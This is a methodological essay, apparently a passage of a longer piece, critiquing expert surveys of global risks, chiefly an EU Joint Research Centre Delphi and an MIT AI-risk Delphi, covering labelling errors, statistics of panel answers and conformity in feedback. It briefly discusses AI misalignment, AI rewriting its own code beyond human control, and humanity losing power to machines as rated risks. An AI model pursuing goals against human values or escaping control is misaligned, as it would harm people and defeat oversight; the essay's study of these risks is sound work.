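| Environmental degradation | pan-generational (68%) | crushing (80%) | existential | existential |
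| "Loss of power by humans" | pan-generational (53%) | crushing (50%) | existential | existential |
| Environmental disasters | trans-generational (48%) | crushing (79%) | globally catastrophic | existential |
| Civil wars in the European Union | trans-generational (49%) | crushing (65%) | globally catastrophic | globally catastrophic |
| Armed conflicts | trans-generational (42%) | crushing (71%) | globally catastrophic | globally catastrophic |

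The label for environmental disasters doesn't match the panel's answers. Only 25% of the panel answered "pan-generational", while 48% chose the narrower "trans-generational". These figures put the risk in the same cell as armed conflicts and civil wars, so it should have the same label. The Joint Research Centre nevertheless concludes from these percentages that the risk is existential.

The organisers may have combined the two widest steps of scope, since 73% of the panel chose one or the other. But doing this for every risk would have made armed conflicts and civil wars existential too, so a mistake is more likely. If the two percentages for scope were swapped in the text, and 48% actually answered "pan-generational", the label is correct. Otherwise the label is wrong, and the panel identified two existential risks rather than three.

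An error in the text is quite possible, because there is at least one other. For poverty, the printed severity shares are 49% crushing, 44% endurable and 10% imperceptible, which add up to 103%, too far above 100% to be explained by rounding.

The Joint Research Centre also states that every risk had at least a local scope, but the printed figures contradict this for two risks. For authoritarianism, 43% of answers were "personal", 27% "global" and 26% "local". For psychological health issues, 35% were "personal" and 30% "local". It seems odd to say that an authoritarian government affects only one person, so some panelists probably meant that it harms people one by one.

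By contrast, the Joint Research Centre lists corruption as less serious than the rule implies. According to the text, the panel's most common answer for scope was global, and 75% rated the severity as endurable. Under the rule, those answers make corruption globally catastrophic.

None of these discrepancies affects "loss of power by humans". Under the rule, its published percentages result in the label "existential", but we can't tell from them how many people thought it was existential.

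### How many people chose both answers

A risk is existential on the grid only if it is both pan-generational and crushing. The Joint Research Centre published the share of the panel that chose each answer, but not the share that chose both, which can be much smaller than either published share.

In an invented example, nine panelists rate a risk. Four answer "pan-generational" and "endurable", three answer "global" and "crushing", and two answer "local" and "crushing". "Pan-generational" is the most common scope, with four votes, and "crushing" is the most common severity, with five. The rule therefore labels the risk existential, although none of the panelists rated it both pan-generational and crushing.

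For a real risk, the published percentages at least limit how many people can have chosen both answers. Suppose that 53 of 100 panelists rate the loss of human power as pan-generational and 50 rate it as crushing. No more than 50 people can have chosen both, since only 50 answered "crushing". At least three must have chosen both, because only 47 people did not answer "pan-generational", and they can account for at most 47 of the 50 "crushing" answers.

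In general, if a share *a* of the panel chose the first answer and a share *b* chose the second, then

max(0, a + b − 100%) ≤ share that chose both ≤ min(a, b)

A useful reference point between these limits is the share we would expect if people's answers on scope and severity were independent. That share is the product of the two individual shares, which for the loss of human power is 0.53 × 0.50, or about 27%.

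| Risk | Pan-generational | Crushing | Both: minimum | Both: if independent | Both: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental degradation | 68% | 80% | 48% | 54% | 68% |
| "Loss of power by humans" | 53% | 50% | 3% | 27% | 50% |
| Environmental disasters | 25% | 79% | 4% | 20% | 25% |

(The calculation assumes that the same people answered both questions, which is nearly but perhaps not exactly true, since some participants skipped questions.)

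The figures therefore set different limits for the three risks. At least 48% of the panel put environmental degradation in the existential cell. For the loss of human power, the number could be as low as two or three people or as high as half of the panel. At most a quarter put environmental disasters there, and the figures don't rule out that more people put armed conflicts there than environmental disasters, since up to 26% may have rated armed conflicts as pan-generational.

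The true share for the loss of human power is probably above 27%, because people who rate one aspect of a risk as extreme tend to rate the other as extreme too, and because the entry covered different events. A panelist who pictured machines that nobody can overrule had reason to choose the top step for both aspects, while one who pictured legal rights for rivers had little reason to answer "crushing". However, some combinations of answers would lower the share. For example, someone who expects humans to live comfortably under the direction of machines forever might answer "pan-generational" and "endurable".

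Each participant answered both questions and the organisers have the answers, so they could count how many people chose both and replace the range of 47 percentage points with a single number.

### Mode, median and joint count

Another weakness of the mode is that it ignores the order of the answers on the scale. For the loss of human power, 50% of respondents answered "crushing". This was exactly half, because with between 68 and 92 respondents, only an even split rounds to 50%. The other half chose a milder answer, either "endurable" or "imperceptible", so "crushing" led "endurable" by exactly the share who answered "imperceptible".

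Strangely, "crushing" was the most common answer, and so produced the highest label, only because some respondents thought humans would barely notice a loss of power. If they had all answered "endurable" instead, the two answers would have tied, even though the panel as a whole would have been more worried.

The median avoids this problem because it accounts for the order of the steps. On scope, the median for the loss of human power is "pan-generational", because more than half of the panel chose that step. On severity, the median falls exactly between "endurable" and "crushing". If one person had chosen "endurable" instead of "crushing", the median would have been "endurable", and the risk would have been labelled globally catastrophic. It would then have been in the same cell as lack of equality, which 41% of the panel rated as pan-generational and 60% as endurable.

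For environmental degradation, the mode and median agree because both answers have clear majorities. They also agree for environmental disasters, but on "trans-generational" and "crushing", so the median wouldn't support the published label either. The median would, however, support the claim that no risk had less than local scope. For authoritarianism and psychological health issues, fewer than half of the panel answered "personal", but "personal" and "local" together account for more than half, so the median is "local" in both cases.

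The mode is easy to explain, and it is always an answer that somebody gave. If the answers on the two scales are independent, combining the most common scope with the most common severity also gives the most common pair. But with 15 cells, few people may have chosen even the most common pair. If the answers on the loss of human power were independent, the existential cell would be the fullest, but it would hold only 27% of the panel.

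A joint count, the number of people in each of the 15 cells, would show all this and whether the panel was split into camps. Beiderbeck and colleagues recommend checking for opposing groups that agree among themselves, because disagreement is often informative in studies of the future. In the European survey, 38% rated discrimination as local and 30% as trans-generational. The organisers' method reduced these answers to "local", so discrimination received no label. If three or four people had moved from "local" to "trans-generational", discrimination would have been labelled as one of the more serious globally catastrophic risks, and that label would also have hidden the disagreement.

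Many Delphi surveys require a minimum level of agreement before they report a group judgment. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 surveys, of which 81% defined consensus as a percentage of participants who agree. One of the experiments they describe used a threshold of 75%. Of the three potentially existential risks, environmental degradation and environmental disasters reach 75% on the severity scale but not on the scope scale, and the loss of human power reaches it on neither.

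The threshold is a convention, and the organisers of the European survey didn't claim to have met one. The level of agreement also depends on how many answers people can choose from. Schifano and Niederberger report that the length of the scale affected results in the experiments they reviewed. If people chose at random, each answer would get about a fifth of the responses on a five-step scale and a third on a three-step scale. By that standard, 53% for "pan-generational" on five steps is a clearer result than 50% for "crushing" on three.

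### How much depends on who happened to answer

Another 92 people with similar backgrounds would have given somewhat different answers. For a random sample, statisticians estimate the size of this effect with the 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share that gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. For a share of about 50%, the margin is 10 percentage points with 92 respondents and 12 with 68. The share who rated the loss of human power as pan-generational was 53%, but it could have been as low as 43% or as high as 63%. The share who gave environmental degradation that rating was 68%, which would probably have stayed above half.

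The mode depends on the gap between the two leading answers, which is even less certain than either answer's share. For example, the results list migration as trans-generational in scope because 35% of the panel chose that answer and 32% chose "global". That is a lead of two or three people, with a margin of error of 17 to 19 points. For the loss of human power, if a tenth of the panel answered "imperceptible", "crushing" would have led "endurable" by ten points. The margin of error for that lead would be about 20 points, so another panel could easily have reversed the order and changed the label.

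These figures are only a rough guide. Schifano and Niederberger note that organisers of Delphi surveys don't choose their panels at random or claim that the results are statistically representative. The formula is also valid only if people answer independently, whereas these participants could see each other's ratings. Nor does it account for the possibility that people who answer such surveys are unusually worried about the future, an error that adding more similar people would not reduce.

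### What the panelists wrote

The comments are often more cautious than the labels. Participants wrote that people could cope with environmental disasters, though this might depend on their scale. They also considered a loss of human power manageable, depending on how it came about. The Joint Research Centre doesn't report how many people made each comment, so a comment may come from one participant or from thirty. Still, a harm that people can cope with or manage doesn't obviously ruin life completely.

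Other comments concern what counts as harm. Participants noted that terrorism kills and injures far fewer people than diseases or drug abuse but has a much greater perceived impact. Somebody who counts fear as harm will rate terrorism higher than somebody who counts only deaths and injuries. Participants also suggested that people could get used to having little privacy, and that having a great deal of it might even make them lonelier. As with plateauing, the rating for loss of privacy depends on whether severity means how people feel or what they have lost.

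Most participants rated discrimination as endurable, but some pointed out that it can be crushing for the groups it affects. Participants also said that society has come to accept a certain level of poverty for other people. They added that talk of less serious threats often distracts from such problems, which suits those who benefit from the present economy. This is partly a complaint about surveys like the one they were answering.

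Two researchers on Beiderbeck's team sorted such comments by type, for example as a belief, a cause-and-effect claim or a misunderstanding, and then checked how often they agreed on the type. The same procedure would have been valuable here, especially if the organisers had linked each comment to its writer's ratings. They could then have seen whether the people who answered "crushing" for a loss of human power were mostly writing about machines.

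### From "potentially existential" to "existential"

The grid has no cell for "potentially existential". The Joint Research Centre calls the three risks "potentially existential" in the abstract but "existential" in the results chapter. The Joint Research Centre (2024) also used both in a July 2024 news item, with "existential" in the picture caption and "potentially existential" in the text. The survey had no question about likelihood, so the panel never rated it, though a reader could take "potentially" to mean that the panel thought an existential outcome possible but not certain.

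Later publications attached further meanings to the results. Ten days after the news item, a blog post by the Joint Research Centre described the study as evaluating the "gravity and urgency" of the risks, although the organisers had deliberately not asked when a risk might strike. The Joint Research Centre's *Preparatory Reading for the Polycrisis Exploration Workshop* (2025) then defined "loss of power by humans", for which the panel had no definition, as less human oversight, agency and control in critical areas such as technology, energy, finance and government, together with less access to land and other resources. This definition is broader than a complete loss of power, and many of the cases it covers are much milder. AI that rewrites its own code beyond human control appears only as "a darker scenario".

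A panel given this definition might have rated the risk lower, because having less oversight of the energy system is much less severe than losing all human power. Nobody can apply the 2024 ratings to the new wording without asking people again.

### Several risks at once

The Joint Research Centre goes well beyond the three labels when it argues that many of the 40 risks would be manageable on their own, but that several together could become globally catastrophic or even existential. Whyte, Trainauskiene and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim in *Polycrisis Exploration Workshop*, a guide for people who run workshops based on the study. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that happen at the same time and make each other worse.

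The general idea is sound. A hospital can get through a power cut if it has fuel for its generator, and a fuel shortage if it has mains electricity. If both happen in the same week, patients die. Rating the two separately would miss this.

Participants in the survey rated each risk separately and were not asked what would happen if two of them coincided. The combined effect can't be calculated from these ratings, because two risks may reinforce each other, be unrelated, or partly cancel out. For example, two of the three risks labelled existential partly cancel out because there is a trade-off between rights for nature and human power.

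It is also easier to see how a combination of crises could make harm more severe than how it could make harm permanent. People might endure a war, a famine or a failing power grid alone but be overwhelmed by all three in the same decade. For the combination to be existential, something would also have to stop them from ever recovering. Anyone arguing for the claim would need to describe that obstacle, because the number of crises alone doesn't show that there is one.

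A survey couldn't cover every combination, because 40 risks make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, but there are ways to narrow them down. Beiderbeck and colleagues used *cross-impact analysis*, in which researchers assess how strongly each development would affect the others and be affected by them. Developments that score high on both deserve the closest look. Whyte and colleagues take a similar approach in workshops where groups choose three risks, list at least three effects of each, and search for loops in which one effect makes another worse. They present the workshop as a way to generate ideas rather than as a prediction or a risk assessment. The organisers of a future survey could describe a few combinations from such workshops in a sentence or two each and ask the panel to rate them on the same scales as the single risks.

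## Rating likelihood as well

The Joint Research Centre left likelihood out of the European survey on the grounds that very serious risks call for preparedness however improbable they are. That reasoning is sensible for some kinds of preparation. Food stores, spare hospital beds and emergency radios help in a flood, a war or an epidemic, so a government can pay for them without knowing which is most likely.

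There are other reasons not to ask about likelihood. An expert may have no basis for deciding whether the chance of a lasting loss of human power is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. A low guess can also do harm if officials take it as permission to ignore the risk. Asking would have added another 40 ratings to a questionnaire that many participants already left unfinished.

Ratings of scope and severity aren't enough when a government has to divide money among risks. In an invented example, a ministry has €100 million and worries about a plague and a comet, which would be equally bad. Spending the whole sum on either would halve its probability. If the plague has a one-in-ten chance of happening this century, the money lowers that chance by five percentage points. If the comet has a one-in-10,000 chance, the money lowers it by 0.005 points. Spending on the plague does a thousand times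 as much good, but the two risks would get the same ratings. The ministry can't avoid the choice by paying for everything either, since 29 of the 40 risks in the European survey came out as globally catastrophic.

Rough estimates would be enough for a choice like this one. Experts who can estimate each probability only to within a factor of ten can still tell whether the plague or the comet is more likely. Timing matters too, because a risk that could strike in five years needs money now, while one that can't arrive before 2100 leaves time for research.

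On balance the case for asking seems stronger, as long as the organisers publish how uncertain the answers are.

### One hundred points per risk

The AI expert Delphi, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew something about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, meaning the difficulty of understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions.

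For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, defined each level for ten areas of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | minor injuries at most | under $10,000 | minor violations at most |
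| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

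The other areas include infrastructure, the environment, human rights and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that applied.

"Severity" in this survey means the overall size of a harm. It combines how many people suffer with how badly each person suffers, which the European survey treated separately. A risk that mildly harms a billion people and one that kills a few thousand could end up at the same severity level.

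Unlike choosing a single word, distributing points lets an expert describe several ways the same risk might turn out. A panelist in the European survey who thought that a loss of human power would probably be mild but might be ruinous had to pick one of the two. An expert in the AI survey could put 60 points on "minor" and 5 on "catastrophic", and the organisers would see both beliefs. Distributing points doesn't help, however, if two experts understand the risk itself differently.

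The experts did the exercise for two scenarios. *Business as usual* assumes that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. *Pragmatic mitigations* assumes that they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. The researchers deliberately kept these descriptions short because they feared that a specific budget would influence the answers without meaning much to anybody. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

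The five-year horizon was a compromise. With a shorter one, experts might have thought only about today's systems, and a horizon of ten or fifteen years would have added a lot of uncertainty.

### Expected severity

The researchers reduced each set of points to a single number, the *expected severity*. This is the average level of harm, weighted by how likely each level is:

expected severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

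Here p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ that of minor harm, and so on up to p₅ for catastrophic harm. The project's online dashboard, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, explains the formula with a made-up risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

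The dashboard plots this number against the probability of at least substantial harm, which in the example is 30% + 15% + 5% = 50%. Both are calculated from the same five probabilities, so a risk that scores high on one will usually score high on the other, and their agreement isn't additional evidence.

A serious weakness of expected severity is that its formula treats the five levels as equally far apart, when they aren't. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm has an expected severity of 3, and so does one that is equally likely to cause negligible or catastrophic harm. But if the harm is measured in deaths, the first risk kills fewer than a hundred people, while the second has an even chance of killing more than a million.

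The probability of catastrophic harm is therefore the better number for comparing very large risks. The researchers report both.

### What the experts answered

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Expected severity | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
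| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. This risk has the same expected severity as dangerous capabilities, though the experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about five percentage points more likely.

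Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%. Three of them are in the table (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization), and the others were environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. No risk fell below 5%.

The researchers calculated the intervals by *bootstrapping*. A computer draws many new panels at random from the actual one, allowing the same expert to appear more than once, and records how much the average changes. Like a margin of error, the interval shows how much the result depends on who happened to answer. It doesn't measure how likely the experts are to be right.

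The intervals are wide enough to make the ranking uncertain. Those for dangerous capabilities and power centralization mostly overlap. The interval for false information includes 10%, so a somewhat different panel could have put it below that threshold, which makes the count of 18 uncertain too.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because they are averages of the experts' probabilities. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, on the project's own website, describes one chart as showing the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but each expert spread their probability across the levels instead of choosing one. An average of 20% could mean that every expert gave catastrophic harm a 20% probability, or that a fifth of them were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. A government would want to know which, because in the second case it would have to find out which group is right. According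 to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts differed sharply over how much probability to give the top level, while their expected severity scores clustered around "substantial".

### How large a catastrophe

AI experts see a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but the threshold for catastrophe is far below the end of civilisation. One million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, and a loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world economy's annual output. The Covid-19 pandemic passed the threshold for deaths several times over. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, passed the threshold for property damage, which is also $100 billion. The top level thus includes a single very destructive hurricane as well as human extinction.

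The survey doesn't show how the experts would have divided their points between the two. Every existential catastrophe on this scale is also catastrophic, so the figures set an upper limit. An expert who gives catastrophic harm 20 points can't consistently give an existential catastrophe in the same period more than 20, though she might give it 15 or almost none.

Estimates are much lower when catastrophe is defined more strictly. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The researchers give the stricter definition as one reason, since one tournament required 800 million deaths. But different people made those forecasts, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

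Financial losses may also have driven many of the answers. The scale equates 99 casualties with $100 million at the top of "substantial", or about $1 million per person. At the start of "catastrophic", it equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or only $100,000 per person. A risk can therefore reach the top level more easily through financial losses than through deaths, and it needs to reach that level in only one area. The researchers suspect that some experts concentrated on money because it is easier to count.

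The threshold was originally even lower, at $10 billion. The researchers raised it after six people had tried out the questionnaire, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They didn't adjust the level below, "severe", which still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

The opposite problem arises with *authoritarian lock-in*, in which a regime becomes so secure that nobody can remove it. If such a regime covered the whole world and lasted indefinitely, it could destroy most of humanity's potential, which would make it existential on Bostrom's definition. Yet this scale puts lock-in on the same level as a million deaths. The researchers concede that it might belong closer to 100 million, and that agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi survey.

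### The risks closest to a loss of human power

None of the 24 risks is called a loss of human power, but three come close.

*Loss of human agency and autonomy* has the most similar name. Its definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It lists possible results such as people feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or becoming "cognitively enfeebled". The risk wasn't among the five with the highest expected severity, so it scored no more than 3.44. With mitigations, its probability of catastrophic harm was between 5% and 10%, because no risk fell below that range and only five other risks were above it.

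*AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values*, usually called misalignment, had an estimated 9% chance of causing catastrophic harm with mitigations. This was eight percentage points lower than the chance under business as usual, which was therefore about 17%.

*Power centralization* was at 18% under business as usual and 11% with mitigations.

None of these figures is the probability that humans lose power. If AI lets a small group dominate everyone else, most people lose power but some humans keep it. A misaligned trading program that destroys $100 billion counts towards the 17% even if its owners switch it off the same afternoon. Somebody who lets an AI system run her life has lost agency even if humanity as a whole remains in charge.

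The lower scores for loss of agency are also only weak evidence that the experts consider it harmless. None of the ten areas of harm covers whether people still make their own decisions, so an expert has to translate the risk into violated rights, damaged democracy or lost money to rate it. The researchers suspect that the thresholds are easier to picture for attacks and weapons than for gradual social change. Five years is also a short time for a gradual change to cause damage, let alone prove permanent, so an expert could put most of her points on "minor" even if she believes that humans will slowly hand everything over to machines by 2060.

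Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that the scale misses something. The researchers showed every expert all 24 risks, including those outside their own field, and asked which three concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and power centralization second with 23.5%. Overreliance came eighth, although it was only 20th by expected severity. The experts may have been weighing harms that the scale doesn't cover, or they may have worried more about subjects they knew less well. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

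The experts disagreed a good deal. In the comments the researchers circulated on misalignment, some experts found the risk implausible because current AI systems have no goals of their own, while others thought it unlikely but possibly "rapidly catastrophic". The average of 17% describes neither view well. The researchers list misalignment and power centralization among the risks on which the experts disagreed more, and explain that there are no past cases to estimate them from.

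The experts surveyed also agreed that ordinary users of AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. They assigned most of the responsibility for the 24 risks to the companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated members of the public as at most moderately responsible, and one expert said this was because the public lacks the influence to reduce the risks. If that is right, most people are already poorly placed to prevent a loss of power that would affect them.

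### What mitigations would change

The two scenarios come closer to answering the ministry's question than anything in the European survey, because they show how much the experts think reasonable efforts would help. The estimated probability of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. The estimate for misalignment fell by a little under half, and the estimate for power centralization by about two fifths. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

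It would be a mistake, however, to allocate a budget according to these reductions. The researchers didn't ask the experts what the mitigations would cost or which ones would work. A large reduction may mean that the experts think the risk is easy to reduce, that they know of work already under way, or that the risk started high and had further to fall. The researchers say their design can't separate these explanations.

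MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also compares its results with standards from other fields. It says that under many frameworks for managing risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and would trigger mandatory measures. The frameworks it cites are American guidelines for dams. Dam engineers can inspect the concrete and study earlier failures, whereas the AI figures, according to the paper, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The comparison is fair only if the experts' beliefs are roughly accurate. If their estimates are ten times too high, most of the 18 risks would be at 1% or 2%, which might still be too high for a million deaths but would be a different finding.

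The 10% line is also just a reference for comparing the risks. The researchers warn that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move some risks across it.

### Why the 24 figures can't be added

Eighteen risks of at least 10% and six of at least 5% add up to at least 210%, so the sum can't be the probability that at least one catastrophe happens.

For two events A and B, the correct rule is

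P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

We subtract the last term because otherwise we would count twice the cases in which both happen. For example, dangerous capabilities are at 21.5% and weapons and cyberattacks are at 21.0%. If the two catastrophes could never happen together, the chance of at least one would be 42.5%. If they were independent, like the rolls of two dice, it would be about 38%. If every catastrophe from weapons were also a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, it would be 21.5%. The last case is plausible because the two categories overlap.

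Risks can also cause one another. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that competitive dynamics are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company releases an unsafe system because it is racing a rival, and criminals use it to shut down a continent's power grid, an expert could count the same disaster under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

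Treating all 24 risks as independent would give a chance of at least 89% that one of them becomes catastrophic by 2030, but the risks are plainly not independent. If they overlapped as much as possible, the same averages would be compatible with a chance of about 22%. The researchers didn't ask for the combined probability, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release on the survey, warns against combining the figures. Asking the experts how likely AI is to cause at least one catastrophe of any kind would have settled what they believe.

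### Two surveys by international institutions

The World Economic Forum and the United Nations also survey people about global risks. Neither survey uses the Delphi method, because respondents don't revise their answers after seeing the group's.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, asked more than 1,300 people to rate the likely impact of 33 risks over two years and over ten. "Likely impact" doesn't clearly separate likelihood from severity. Someone who thinks a risk is severe but improbable could reasonably give it a high or a low score, and the score wouldn't show which she meant. The two time horizons are useful, though. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, a difference the European survey couldn't detect.

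The *United Nations Global Risk Report*, published in 2025, compares how important respondents consider each risk with how well prepared they think international institutions are for it. The Joint Research Centre could usefully have asked about preparedness too. If serious risks call for preparedness whatever their probability, a government needs to know which of them it is least prepared for.

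## What feedback and revision do to the answers

An ordinary questionnaire could have collected all the ratings described so far. A Delphi survey also gives participants feedback and lets them revise their answers. This usually brings the answers closer together, as Dalkey found in the 1960s, but closer agreement doesn't show that the answers have improved.

### Two explanations for convergence

A panelist may change her answer because she reads a colleague's reason and realises that she overlooked something. She may also be conforming, moving towards the majority because she sees that most of the panel disagrees with her, without having learned anything about the subject.

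Simple arithmetic shows what pure conformity does. Suppose that every panelist moves part of the way to the median:

new answer = old answer + w × (median − old answer)

Here *w* is the fraction of the distance to the median that she moves, between 0 and 1. If *w* is one half for everybody, each revision halves the spread, so after three revisions the spread is one eighth of what it was. But nobody has crossed the median, so the median and its error are unchanged.

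The result changes somewhat if some people conform more than others. In *Delphi Inquiry Systems*, Parenté and Anderson-Parenté (1987) built on an idea of Dalkey's and distinguished "holdouts", who know more and keep their answers, from "swingers", who know less and move. Suppose the true answer is 40 and five panelists say 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The two highest hold out, and the two lowest move halfway to the median of 30, which gives 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 and raises the average from 30 to 33. Conformity has improved the average, but only because the people who kept their answers were better informed. The median is still 30. It can improve only if somebody moves past it, which people have little reason to do unless they have learned something.

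Organisers need each person's answer from every round to tell whether people are learning or conforming. If they are learning, the least accurate should change their answers most, and a good argument from a minority should sometimes persuade members of the majority. If they are conforming, they should move towards the majority whatever the arguments. The best test gives some groups only numbers, some groups reasons, and some groups no feedback. The last are needed because people may improve simply by thinking about a question again.

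### What the experiments found

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than groups that talked freely face to face in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

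These counts favour Delphi, but they don't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright also pointed out that the typical laboratory version differed from the original method. The participants were often students, and the feedback was often a median or an average without reasons.

Some of the improvement may come from answering again rather than from feedback. In *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, Boje and Murnighan (1982) found that Delphi groups became less accurate over the rounds, while people who answered again without feedback became more accurate. Parenté and colleagues (1984), in *An Examination of Factors Contributing to Delphi Accuracy*, also attributed the improvement they found to repetition.

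Newer experiments have produced conflicting results on whether seeing other people's numbers helps. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions, each five times in a row. When the students could see other people's estimates, the estimates converged but the group did not become more accurate, and the students became more confident. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested 1,360 people and found that group averages improved when each participant saw the answers of only a few others. The less accurate people revised more, much as the theory of holdouts and swingers predicts. But the improvement depended on who saw whose answers. If everybody sees the answers of the same prominent person, the group follows her whether or not she is right.

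### False feedback and the pull of the majority

Some researchers tested conformity by showing their panels a made-up summary of the group's answers as if it were real. If panelists move their answers towards that summary, they can't have learned anything true from it.

Cyphert and Gant (1971) describe such a test in *The Delphi Technique*, a case study of a survey about the goals of a school of education. Participants first rated one goal below average. The organisers then falsely told them that the panel had rated it highly, and they raised their rating to above average. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) also found in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology* that false feedback drew answers towards it. The school survey is especially relevant here because the importance of a goal, like the severity of a loss of human power, is partly a question of values, so participants could not look up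 a right answer and use it to resist the feedback.

Giving people reasons as feedback seems to help, though not always. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (Rowe and Wright, 1996) compared feedback of reasons, feedback of statistics, and no feedback. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but when they did, their forecasts tended to become more accurate, as we would expect if they were learning.

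In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts or does it simply induce consensus amongst judgmental forecasters?*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) found that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on how people changed their forecasts, whether or not they also saw reasons. Accuracy didn't increase over the rounds. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) suggest an explanation from research in social psychology: weighing arguments takes effort, so people who lack the knowledge or motivation for it rely on easier cues, such as how many others hold a view.

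The evidence therefore supports both explanations. Feedback can teach people something, but numbers alone mostly tell them where the majority is.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman already suspected in 1974 that much of the convergence was conformity. He compared Delphi with the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires and found that Delphi's users rarely checked whether their questions were reliable or their forecasts valid. He also thought that anonymity let experts answer carelessly, because nobody would hold them to account.

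Goldschmidt (1975) conceded in *Scientific inquiry or political critique?* that many Delphi surveys had been poor, but replied that it was a mistake to judge the method by its worst applications. Coates (1975) argued in *In defense of Delphi* that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi collects considered judgment on questions for which there is no scientific knowledge.

Goldschmidt's reply is fair, and the later comparisons partly support it, since even simplified Delphi groups usually did better than plain averages. Coates's reply frees Delphi from the demand that it deliver scientific knowledge, but if nobody can check the judgments, organisers can't claim that feedback made them more accurate. They can only claim that the panel thought about the question more carefully, and Sackman was right that they should show evidence for that too.

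### What carries over to long-term risks

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers or forecasts that people could soon check, but nobody can check answers about the fate of all future generations in this way.

Feedback can clear up misunderstandings about questions on the distant future almost as well as it does for nearer-term questions, because this doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. For example, a panelist who reads that others took "loss of power by humans" to mean legal rights for rivers learns that she was rating a different event.

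Exchanging reasons can also show why experts disagree. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that influenza research causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which combines the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected with the chance that safety measures then fail, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Exchanging only the final estimates would have shown the two sides how much they disagreed. To make progress, they would have had to compare the numbers they put into the model.

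The theory of holdouts and swingers is much harder to apply to long-term risks. A panelist who won't change an estimate of Switzerland's population may well have looked it up, but one who won't change an estimate of whether AI will permanently disempower humanity may be well informed, stubborn or publicly committed to a position. There are no past results from which to tell which it is. If the most stubborn panelists are also the most mistaken, conformity moves the average in the wrong direction.

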